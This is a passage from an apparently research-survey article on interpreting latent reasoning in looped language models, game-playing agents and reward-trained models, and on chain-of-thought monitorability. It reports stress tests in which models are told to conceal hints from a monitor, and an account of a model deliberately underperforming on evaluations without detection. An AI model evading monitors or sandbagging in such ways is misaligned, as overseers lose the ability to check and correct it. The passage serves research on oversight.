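| First repeated layer, R1 | 5, 3, 1, "answer" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Last repeated layer, R4 | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

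With the logit lens, many of the top five tokens were numbers after R1, R2 and R3, but almost none were after R4. With the coda lens, nearly all were numbers after R4, and almost none were after R1 or R2. The average rank of Huginn's predicted token, meaning its position when tokens are sorted by score, rose and fell with every loop, whereas GPT-2's readout improved smoothly.

Huginn carries the state after R4 into its next loop, so this state is the closest equivalent to a latent thought. The plain logit lens fails on it, as the tool-dependence argument predicts, but the coda, which learned to decode this state during pretraining, recovers numbers from it. Someone who used only the logit lens would have wrongly concluded that the state contains nothing readable. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs from the other layers because its output has to work as input to both the next loop and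 the coda.

### Tracking an intermediate result through the loops

Lu and colleagues then tracked the tokens for the intermediate result and the final answer through the loops. In 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. If the model works in steps, 6 should rise towards the top of the ranking before 7. They chose 67 arithmetic problems that Huginn answered correctly and in which the two results were different single digits. To avoid the swings between layers, they applied the logit lens only after R3 and the coda lens only after R4.

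The tokens for the answer and the intermediate result both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the answer generally ahead. Around the sixth loop, the order reversed in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer using the intermediate result, but they left this for later work. They found little evidence of step-by-step latent reasoning, though they did not rule it out.

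As a control, they tracked the rank of the token "the" alongside the other two. A digit that plays no part in the sum would be a stricter control. Any digit should rise once the model recognises that a number comes next, so the early rise of the 6 may have nothing to do with multiplication. The same objection applies to evidence for latent reasoning, including the reversal at the sixth loop.

They also decoded only the last position in the text, where the answer will appear. Huginn runs its loops at every position, so it could compute 2 × 3 at an earlier token and use attention to carry the result to the last position. The intermediate result might then never rank highly at the last position. Patching the earlier positions would test this, and Lu and colleagues recommend patching as a next step.

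Huginn may also have had little latent reasoning to find. It answered only 19% of the one-digit sums correctly. On school maths, more loops barely helped when it had to answer without written steps:

| Loops | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 4.70% |
| 128 | 4.93% |
| 256 | 4.62% |

Increasing the number of loops from 4 to 32 added 24 correct answers on a test of 1,319 problems. With written reasoning and 64 loops, Huginn scored 24.87% under strict answer-format rules and 38.13% under looser ones.

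We therefore can't tell from these results whether the tools or the model failed. Ouro would be a better model to test, because its loops seem to contribute more. Zhu and colleagues report that its two versions match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In their controlled experiments, models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops, but looping greatly improved performance on tasks that require combining facts.

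### States that repeat in a cycle

A later study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), helps explain why Huginn's readouts swing so regularly. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues tested Huginn, the smaller Ouro, a looped model called Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 school maths problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

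A model has settled when a full loop returns the state it started from, which mathematicians call a fixed point. The layers inside the loop can still produce different states. Write the loop as S(X) = R4(R3(R2(R1(X)))), leaving out the repeated input e, and suppose that S(X) = X. The state after the first layer is Y = R1(X). Running the other three layers and then the first again gives

R1(R4(R3(R2(Y)))) = R1(S(X)) = R1(X) = Y

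so Y repeats as well, and so do the states after the second and third layers. The model travels round the same small circuit in every loop.

This fits what Lu and colleagues saw. If R3 and R4 are at different points on the cycle, a lens can work on one and fail on the other in every loop. It also fits the flat accuracy beyond 32 loops, because further loops add nothing new once the state has settled. Any sequence of reasoning steps would have to occur in the first few loops, before that happens.

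**Why the states settle.** Blayney and colleagues trace the stability mainly to feeding the question back in at every loop. For some looped models, one can write an update as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

where the matrix A carries over the old state, B brings in the question, and R covers everything nonlinear. If the spectral radius of A, roughly the factor by which each loop scales the old state in the long run, is below 1, the linear part of the old state fades. In the converted Llama it is 0.48, so about 0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5% would remain after five loops. The nonlinear part can preserve information for longer, but an intermediate result that the model needs only briefly may well disappear from later states. The formula doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale their states as they go.

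Blayney and colleagues also compared the layers of looped models with the stages of processing in ordinary language models, where early layers tend to mix information between words and late layers refine the prediction. In many looped models, each loop repeats these stages. Ouro's pattern of mixing closely resembles that of the Llama family, but Huginn's resembles that of no ordinary model they knew of. They attribute Huginn's unusual pattern to its rescaling at every layer, which suppresses the extreme values that usually cause the stages.

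So Lu and colleagues' negative result comes from the model whose layers behave least like the ones researchers developed the logit lens for. Such tools might work better on Ouro. But similar attention patterns show only that two models' computations are organised similarly, and Blayney and colleagues did not try to identify intermediate results in the states.

### An answer that appears in one loop

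Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a much smaller looped model, with 30 million parameters and four repeated layers. It learned no human language, and its training data described an artificial world of 200 entities and 10 kinds of relation, which give 2,000 facts. The test required it to follow chains of up to ten relations. A chain of three is like asking for the employer of the neighbour of someone's teacher.

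Lam-Muir applied the model's own vocabulary readout after each loop on 340 new questions. The correct answer first reached the top after a median of one loop for one-link questions and four loops for ten-link questions. It got there abruptly. A useful measure is the margin

m = score of the correct answer − highest score of any other answer

which is positive when the correct answer leads. On ten-link questions, the median margin was −0.84 just before the answer took the lead and 6.35 in the next loop. The second figure means that the model considered the correct answer about e^6.35 ≈ 570 times as likely as its nearest rival. In other loops, the margin typically changed by only 0.07.

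The entities along the chain, such as the teacher and the neighbour, didn't meet Lam-Muir's criterion for being readable at any loop, chain length or stage of training. Yet the model could answer nearly all the questions, so unlike Huginn it was doing computation that the readout missed. It covers ten links in about four loops, so it must handle several links in some loops, and a readout taken only at the end of each loop could miss entities that are present only partway through. The model might also combine links in an order other than the obvious one, or hold the entities in a form that W doesn't decode. Lam-Muir did not change any states, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

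The result goes against the simplest version of the tool-dependence argument. This model had no language in its training, yet a vocabulary readout could decode its answers because it had learned to output them. It never had to output the intermediate entities. Training on the output may matter more here than resemblance to human language. Lam-Muir also cites another looped model, DiscoLoop, whose intermediate entities were readable on two-link questions, so looping itself doesn't make them unreadable.

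The state's weak ties to language did not keep Lam-Muir from misreading it either. Lam-Muir found that the state moved least at the loop where the answer appeared, and interpreted this as a pause in the computation. Lam-Muir withdrew that interpretation after further checks showed that the dip reflected changes in the vector's length. After the answer appeared, about 96% of the squared movement was a change in length alone, which doesn't affect the readout because the model rescales the state first. A graph of vector movements can mislead readers, just as the deceptively sensible words in the misreading argument can.

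Lam-Muir trained the model using a published recipe and the same random seed as the original, so a model with other starting weights might behave differently.

### Written reasoning with more loops

Looped models can also write out their reasoning, and overseers may care more about whether that text stays informative than about decoding the loops. More loops let a model compute more between words, so it may need to write less. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* by running the reasoning versions of both Ouro models with four, six and eight loops.

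Wang and colleagues included the correct answer in the prompt as the user's guess in five of their eight tasks. In the other three, they included a condition that should affect the answer. A second language model then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned and used this information. They also ran stress tests in which they told the model being tested to conceal the information or to avoid being caught by a monitor.

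Their score allows for questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway. If P₀ is the share of correct answers without the hint and P₁ the share with it, then at least

R = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

of the correct answers with the hint depend on it. The score is the share of those correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by R, with a maximum of 1. Suppose a hint raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. R is then 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and a monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers scores 0.3 / 0.375 = 0.8.

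When the prompt told the smaller Ouro to conceal the hint, three tasks showed clear declines:

| Task | Score with four loops | Score with eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The larger Ouro showed the same downward trend on these tasks. On the other five tasks, scores from written reasoning alone stayed fairly stable. Because the weights are the same at every depth, differences in training can't explain the declines. Accuracy stayed similar on most tasks, and changes in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in the score.

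However, eight loops is twice as many as Ouro normally uses. Blayney and colleagues found that models whose states don't settle behave inconsistently when run for more loops than they were trained with. Some of the decline may therefore come from running Ouro for more loops than usual, and a model trained with eight loops might write different reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. The models also differ in training data and methods, which could hide a modest effect of looping. The two comparisons together suggest that extra loops can help a model leave things out when it has a reason to, but that the number of loops matters more than whether a model loops at all.

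### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

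OpenAI has acknowledged the technique only indirectly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied publicly to the report without denying it. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Outside researchers have remained cautious. In October, Wang and colleagues described Astra's looped design as speculation, and on 5 December draganover (2026) still wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Astra was "reportedly" a looped model.

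Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, OpenAI's model from 2023. Depth means the number of computing steps a model must do in sequence before it writes a token. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra's limit would be about 200, which could mean 200 different layers or 50 layers repeated four times. For comparison, the larger Ouro applies 48 layers four times, a depth of 192. The figure gives an upper limit on how long Astra can reason without writing, but doesn't show how much of its depth comes from loops.

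OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in unrelated text. The overview doesn't mention looping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, which includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

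It is not known whether looping caused the decline. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he pointed to models becoming better at reasoning without writing and at managing their own reasoning, and to training that mixes reasoning with communication. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) partly supports him. It found that models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, but that some architectural changes also improve this kind of reasoning. Only a comparison between Astra and a matched model without loops could show how much looping contributed.

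### How safety researchers responded

Some of the strongest reactions came before Pachocki's reply. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

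Pachocki's figure partly addressed this criticism, because a model of that depth still has to write down much of its reasoning. But according to Kahn, several experts had worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that once one leading company used loops, competitors might adopt them and add more loops until the written reasoning no longer mattered.

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed that companies report "opaque serial depth", the amount of consecutive computation a model can do without expressing it in text. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, which would cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and let outsiders test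 whether their models can learn to hide their reasoning.

Serial depth is easier to verify than monitorability, since an evaluator could establish it from interviews without seeing the full design. Redwood Research acknowledges that serial depth doesn't fully measure communication between models, which could share internal states while adding little depth. It also wouldn't detect language drift, a change in a model's wording during training, because drifted text still counts as text. Two models with the same depth could also differ greatly in how well researchers can decode their loops, as Huginn and Ouro might.

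## Networks trained on games or by reward alone

Looped models still learn from human text, even though nobody shows them what each loop should compute. Some game-playing networks have never processed a word and are trained by reinforcement learning, using a score for how well they played. If researchers can work out what such a network computes, interpretation doesn't require a natural-language prior.

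### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward, with no built-in simulator of how moves change the board. Its network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

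Bush and colleagues guessed which facts a planner would need. For each square, they asked which direction the agent would next step onto it from, and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Both questions have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. They let the agent play 3,000 levels, labelled the squares with what it later did there, and trained linear probes on the 32 numbers at each square. Each probe has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the visible board.

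The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive passes, these paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed course when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra passes.

To find out whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. At chosen squares, they added the probe's weights w(k) for a direction k to the stored numbers g:

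g′ = g + w(k)

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
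| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. But the trained weights worked much better in every layer, and the plans decoded afterwards followed the new route. This intervention succeeded more fully than any swap in CODI because it changed a whole sequence of later moves as the decoded content predicted.

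### Reading the plan without probes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another agent with the same design and found that they didn't need probes. Each layer of the agent stores 32 numbers for each square of the board, and a channel is one of these numbers viewed across the whole board. They inspected the agent's 96 channels one at a time. In 59 of them, high values traced the future path of a box or the agent. For example, one channel is high at squares from which a box will move right.

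They then repeatedly erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

Changing the box channels directly made the agent take a different move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when the change was made using a probe. For channels that track the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore mix information the network uses with information it doesn't, even in a network with no language in it. Correlations alone can cause this kind of error, which the misreading argument attributes to language-like vectors.

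The researchers also worked out from the network's weights how it builds a plan. Some weights extend a path by one square in the channel's direction. Others put negative values at walls and other obstacles, and these values spread back along a path and delete it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers predicted from this account that multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 would make longer paths stable. With that change, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

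Even here, researchers could not explain 21 of the 96 channels. Although the agent's states have no tie to language, the network's design ties them closely to the board, which also made them much easier to interpret. Each layer reserves a place for every square, so researchers knew where to look for facts about that square.

### Othello and the wrong variables

Earlier studies of the Othello model show how easily researchers can look for the wrong facts. The model is a small network, similar to a language model, trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. It learned to predict legal next moves, not to win, without being given the board or the rules. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers tried to decode the board from the model's hidden states. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares did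 poorly. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

The natural conclusion was that the model stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The model plays both sides, and it stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. At each layer, they compared three probes, with these results at their best layers:

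| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, black or white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black or white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours or empty | 99.6% |

The arithmetic explains the failure. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc is then

c = m × p

where +1 means black. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it can't multiply m by p even if the hidden state contains both. A non-linear probe can. The 75% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 46% of squares are empty over a typical game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%.

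Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the hidden states. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predicted moves contained an average of 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.10 after an edit that switched a disc's owner. So the model uses these variables, and the earlier probes failed because their labels were poorly chosen. Someone who searches latent thoughts for an equation in its textbook form could make the same mistake.

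### What games make easy

In a game, researchers know the rules and can work out the true state of the board at every move. They can label millions of examples with little effort, and they can alter a position and know exactly which moves should follow. They also have a short list of plausible variables to look for, such as who owns a square or where a box will go.

Networks do not always use the information that can be read from them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board in a one-layer Othello model that played legal moves about 95% of the time, but the model did not use it to choose those moves, whereas a four-layer model did. In the eight-layer model, Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. The model probably has a simpler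 way to find the correct moves when few squares are empty, although editing the board representation still changed its moves.

Richer environments require more indirect tests. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent trained by reward on Crafter, a survival game with resources, tools and monsters. They changed one feature of a scene at a time and recorded the effect on the agent's estimate of its future reward. They concluded that this estimate reflects a learned model of the game. But because they changed the input and not the hidden states, the test shows which features affect the estimate, not how the network stores them.

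For language-model agents, even the labels are uncertain. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tried to decode how good each available action was from the agent's hidden states. For clicks, the researchers first had to estimate each action's value by sampling 40 continuations, and they had to assume that the agent also ranks better actions higher, whatever measure it uses. The values could be decoded, but they did not determine the agent's choices. For an unfamiliar research problem, researchers may have no list of candidate variables to start from and no easy way to check candidates.

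### How reward can change a model's wording

Reward training of a language model differs from game training because the model already has a language to lose. Many developers use a method called GRPO. As Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, explains, it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward r(i) with the group's average:

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

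If one of four responses is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct response has an advantage of A = 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and the others have about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the correct response more likely, including any odd wording in its reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied where this leads. They define a model's language drift as its distance from human text:

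LD(π) = average over prompts x of D(P(z, y | x), π(z, y | x))

Here P is the distribution of human writing, π is the model's distribution, z is the reasoning, y is the answer and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nobody can calculate P, but it can still appear in a proof.

The three theorems assume that the reward depends only on the final answer.

Sullivan and Koller prove that reward training allows a model's reasoning to drift without limit from human-like writing. Their proof mixes the original model with more and more of a second model, which always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the best answer. This increases the drift without ever lowering the reward. The sequence of mixtures counts as training because they define a training run as any sequence of models whose reward never falls. The proof doesn't suggest that a real training method would take this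 path.

**Supervised training limits drift from human text.** The model learns to imitate fixed examples of reasoning and answers. Its distance from those examples can't grow during training, and their distance from human text is fixed, so there is a limit to how far the model can be from human text. That limit may be high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular run trained by reward.

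Raising any cap on drift allows a higher reward. The researchers conclude that developers cannot fully prevent drift without giving up some performance.

### Does readable reasoning cost performance?

The third theorem sounds the most worrying for overseers, but it depends heavily on the definition. The drift splits into two parts:

LD(π) = average D(human reasoning, model's reasoning) + average D(human answers, model's answers, given the same reasoning)

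A model can keep its reasoning identical to human text and still drift through the second part. Suppose that people who write a certain chain of reasoning end with the right answer 90% of the time. If a model writes the same reasoning but gives a wrong answer with probability q, the second part is

0.9 ln(0.9 / (1 − q)) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / q)

This is 0.37 when q is one in a thousand and 1.06 when q is one in a million, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. By this measure, a model that has only stopped making mistakes counts as having drifted.

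Sullivan and Koller grant that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that it is still language drift. They argue that on a task people usually get wrong, a model that copies human reasoning and then answers correctly must have given the reasoning a new meaning. That may be true if the model copies the faulty reasoning, but it could instead write, in plain English, the correct solution that only a few people would find. The definition also counts this as drift, because the model no longer writes the mistakes that people usually make.

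Drift can also be low when a model often writes gibberish. A model that writes ordinary human text half the time and gibberish the other half has a drift of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, less than that of the nearly perfect model above. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that readable reasoning and high reward conflict.

There is some practical evidence that readability and performance can conflict. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by reward without first teaching it to imitate written reasoning, and the model's reasoning mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. Sullivan and Koller recount that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. This is a single case with one kind of penalty, and they note that bilingual people mix languages too.

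### Reward and imitation on the same problems

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school maths, five times by reward and five times on written solutions. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they cut it off after each tenth and had three other models guess the final answer. These readers were given only the reasoning, not the question. In a second test, the readers were the other runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

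The last two columns below give the total difference in legibility between the two kinds of training. A negative number means that reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After supervised training | Difference for other models | Difference for sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
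| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The "before" figures count a response as correct if its first or last answer was right, because the untrained models tended to keep going after answering and invent new questions. Most of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour, but not when it only has to bring out an existing ability. The results fit this explanation, and the pattern held when they compared versions with similar accuracy. But the evidence comes from one dataset and only one model that was already competent, Qwen, which differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy.

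The drifted text is still recognisably English. In one problem, a man takes a newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", but still reached the correct answer, $70. In another, it wrote 2 − 25 = 23 where it should have subtracted 2 from 25. An overseer who took these lines literally would form a false belief, as they could from a misleading readout of a latent thought. The model does rely on the text, since the probability of its original answer fell by about 0.6 to 0.7 when the researchers replaced its reasoning with that from another problem.

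Some of the difference in legibility may come from familiar style and padding. The supervised models imitate the dataset's own solutions, and the readers may well have seen that style in training. The reward-trained models also pad their reasoning by restating the question, which can push the decisive number into a later tenth of that reasoning.

### If every run has its own idiom

For Llama and Gemma, reward-trained runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, even though all began with the same model and data. If so, an overseer can't rely on a model from one run to interpret a model from another. A dictionary of one model's odd phrases would be of little use for the next, and a decoder trained on one model's latent thoughts might fail on another's.

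However, the readers in this test had also gone through reward training, which may have made them worse at guessing answers from fragments in general. Comparing how well each run follows its own reasoning with how well it follows a sister run's would separate the two explanations. If a run did no better on its own text, private idioms wouldn't be the cause.

Even if every model represents information in its own way, a method for interpreting one model may carry over to others. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more Sokoban networks that had been trained independently. They had to label the channels again, which they did automatically by checking which future moves each channel predicted, but they found the same path-extending weights and the same competition between routes.

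### Illegible reasoning that may still help

Larger models have produced much stranger text. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that removing the illegible parts considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models could use text that people couldn't read.

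Part of this evidence has since collapsed. Jose had accessed DeepSeek's R1 through an outside hosting company. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the experiment with a different company:

| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

Nostalgebraist calculated these figures from both sets of data, and Jose's paper gives 29.4% for the middle row. On questions where R1 had been highly illegible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% from the second host. The gibberish probably came from a fault in how the first company ran the model, not from something R1 had learned from reward.

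Jose accepted that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but still found the results on models using illegible text interesting and thought the findings for Qwen models depended less on the host. Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning might help a model, but less than readable reasoning would. nostalgebraist's comparison doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't include a case where the illegible passages are removed and nothing replaces them.

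The faulty host doesn't explain o3's strangeness, and commenters on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about what does. One who had studied o3's transcripts argued that reward training produces drift by default, and that other companies' models are readable because those companies also trained the reasoning to be readable. On this account, unusual word use grew during o3's reward training, but the endless repetitions came mostly from later safety training. Another objected that no other company's models are nearly as strange as o3, even though some probably had more reward training, and that one could explain away any readable model by assuming unseen countermeasures. Companies rarely publish how they train written reasoning, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement by examining finished models.

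Studies that compare a model before and after reward training tend to find small changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the reasoning of reward-trained models stays close to the original model's patterns, with changes at a few critical tokens, while models trained on examples move further away. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reward with its written reasoning switched off. When they amplified the resulting change in its weights, the model began to produce the marker that ends its reasoning, although it had never produced the one that starts it. Reward training seems to have brought back a way of reasoning the model already had.

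### Latent thoughts before and after reward

Kshirsagar tested latent thoughts directly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned to comment on chess positions. Coconut's method replaced the first parts of the commentary with four latent thoughts. Reward training then scored the model's moves on legality and quality. Kshirsagar replaced the latent thoughts in 100 positions, both before and after the reward training.

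| Latent thoughts | Legal moves before reward training | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| The same average vector every time | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of similar length | 48% | 60% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Set to zero | 1% | 9% |

The model played just as many legal moves with an average or random vector as with its own thoughts, so their content didn't matter at either stage. The collapse with a zero vector probably happened because the model had never received that input before. Reward training made the model better at producing legal moves, but not at chess. It chose the best move about 10% of the time throughout, no more often than if it had picked legal moves at random.

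This experiment can't show whether reward makes latent thoughts more alien, because the model didn't need them before the reward training, and the reward adjusted only the probabilities of the words that came after them. Kshirsagar also trained a version in which the reward could change the thoughts themselves, and its share of legal moves rose from 44% to 50%. But each thought in that version was the embedding of a single word, so it was closely tied to language.

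Newer methods let reward shape the vectors themselves. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds random noise to mixtures of word embeddings, so that training can favour the variations that lead to correct answers. Its thoughts stay close to the vocabulary. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) samples several latent thoughts for a question and several answers from each. A thought that leads to three correct answers out of four gets a value of 0.75, and training favours thoughts with above-average values. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) goes furthest from language, because it builds each thought from a learned list of vectors instead of the vocabulary:

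p = softmax(W(enc) h)

thought = W(dec)ᵀ y

where y is a noisy version of p. Both matrices change during reward training, and nothing in this step refers to a word.

### Will such thoughts be more alien?

Researchers who studied CODI in December 2025 expected that pure reward training might produce more alien representations. Their reasoning is sound in one respect. A model could change the coordinates of its latent thoughts without changing any answer, as with the rotated copy of GPT-2, so rewarding answers does not favor readable coordinates.

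A model that starts from language will probably keep much of its old coding under reward training, as the before-and-after studies of text suggest, because reward gives it no reason to change unless the task requires something new. Even Abstract Chain-of-Thought, whose reserved tokens begin with no meaning, needed written reasoning to get started. A coding not derived from language is more plausible after long reward training on problems that the original model can't solve, and in networks that never learned a language.

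"Alien" can also mean that the content matches no human concept, however researchers decode it. The game studies are evidence against this being generally true of networks trained without language. The Sokoban agent's channels hold paths, and its weights extend them from both ends, much as a programmer might design a search. The Othello network's variables looked alien until researchers tested for "mine" and "yours". However, people fully understand the rules of both games, and a model that finds a new kind of proof may use intermediate ideas that nobody has named.

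Kshirsagar's design, which repeats the same interventions before and after reward training, could test the forecast if the model depended on its latent thoughts and the reward training affected them. If only the vocabulary readouts worsened, that would suggest the model was encoding the same content in new coordinates. If probes also failed, but swapping latent thoughts between problems still transferred the answers, the model would be using content that the researchers had not thought to look for.

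## Fluent translations of hidden states that may be wrong

If reward training changed how a model encodes its latent thoughts, the logit lens would still return words. A word can look sensible but describe the hidden state badly, and readers can't detect the error from the word alone. The same is true when a hidden state is translated into a fluent sentence.

### Does Llama work in English?

Even a sensible readout can be hard to interpret, as a debate about multilingual models shows. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2, whose pretraining text was 89.7% English. As *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) recounts, they prompted the model to translate words between two non-English languages and decoded its intermediate hidden states, which often yielded the English equivalents. When the model translated the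 French "fleur" into the Chinese 花, for example, the readout might show "flower".

One explanation is that Llama translates into English and back. Another is that the hidden state holds a concept that belongs to no particular language. The lens can only represent this concept as a token, and it outputs the English word if that word's row in the output matrix W gives the highest score. A model trained mostly on English would probably place shared concepts close to English words, so both explanations predict the same readout.

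*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that some models go through English more often than others. Aya-23-35B, which had more multilingual training, did so less often, while Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual model tested, did so most often. In one Dutch example, researchers looked for "vegetables" in the readout of Llama 3.1 70B when it wrote "groenten". They had to mark words such as "water" separately because these are spelled the same in Dutch and English, so a match doesn't show which language the model was using.

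The study also steered the models by adding a direction for a topic to their hidden states. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), which summarizes the study, reports that directions learned from English text transferred to other languages more reliably. It also summarizes an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that components shared by all languages worked alongside language-specific ones and that English often dominated when languages competed. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) argues instead that large models often work in a separate subspace for each language, but it also relies on the logit lens.

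*LinguaMap* (2026) sums up this research as evidence of internal "English-thinking". The readouts alone can't support that conclusion. To test it, researchers would have to change the state that decodes to an English word and see what happens to the output in the other language.

### Training a model to describe hidden states

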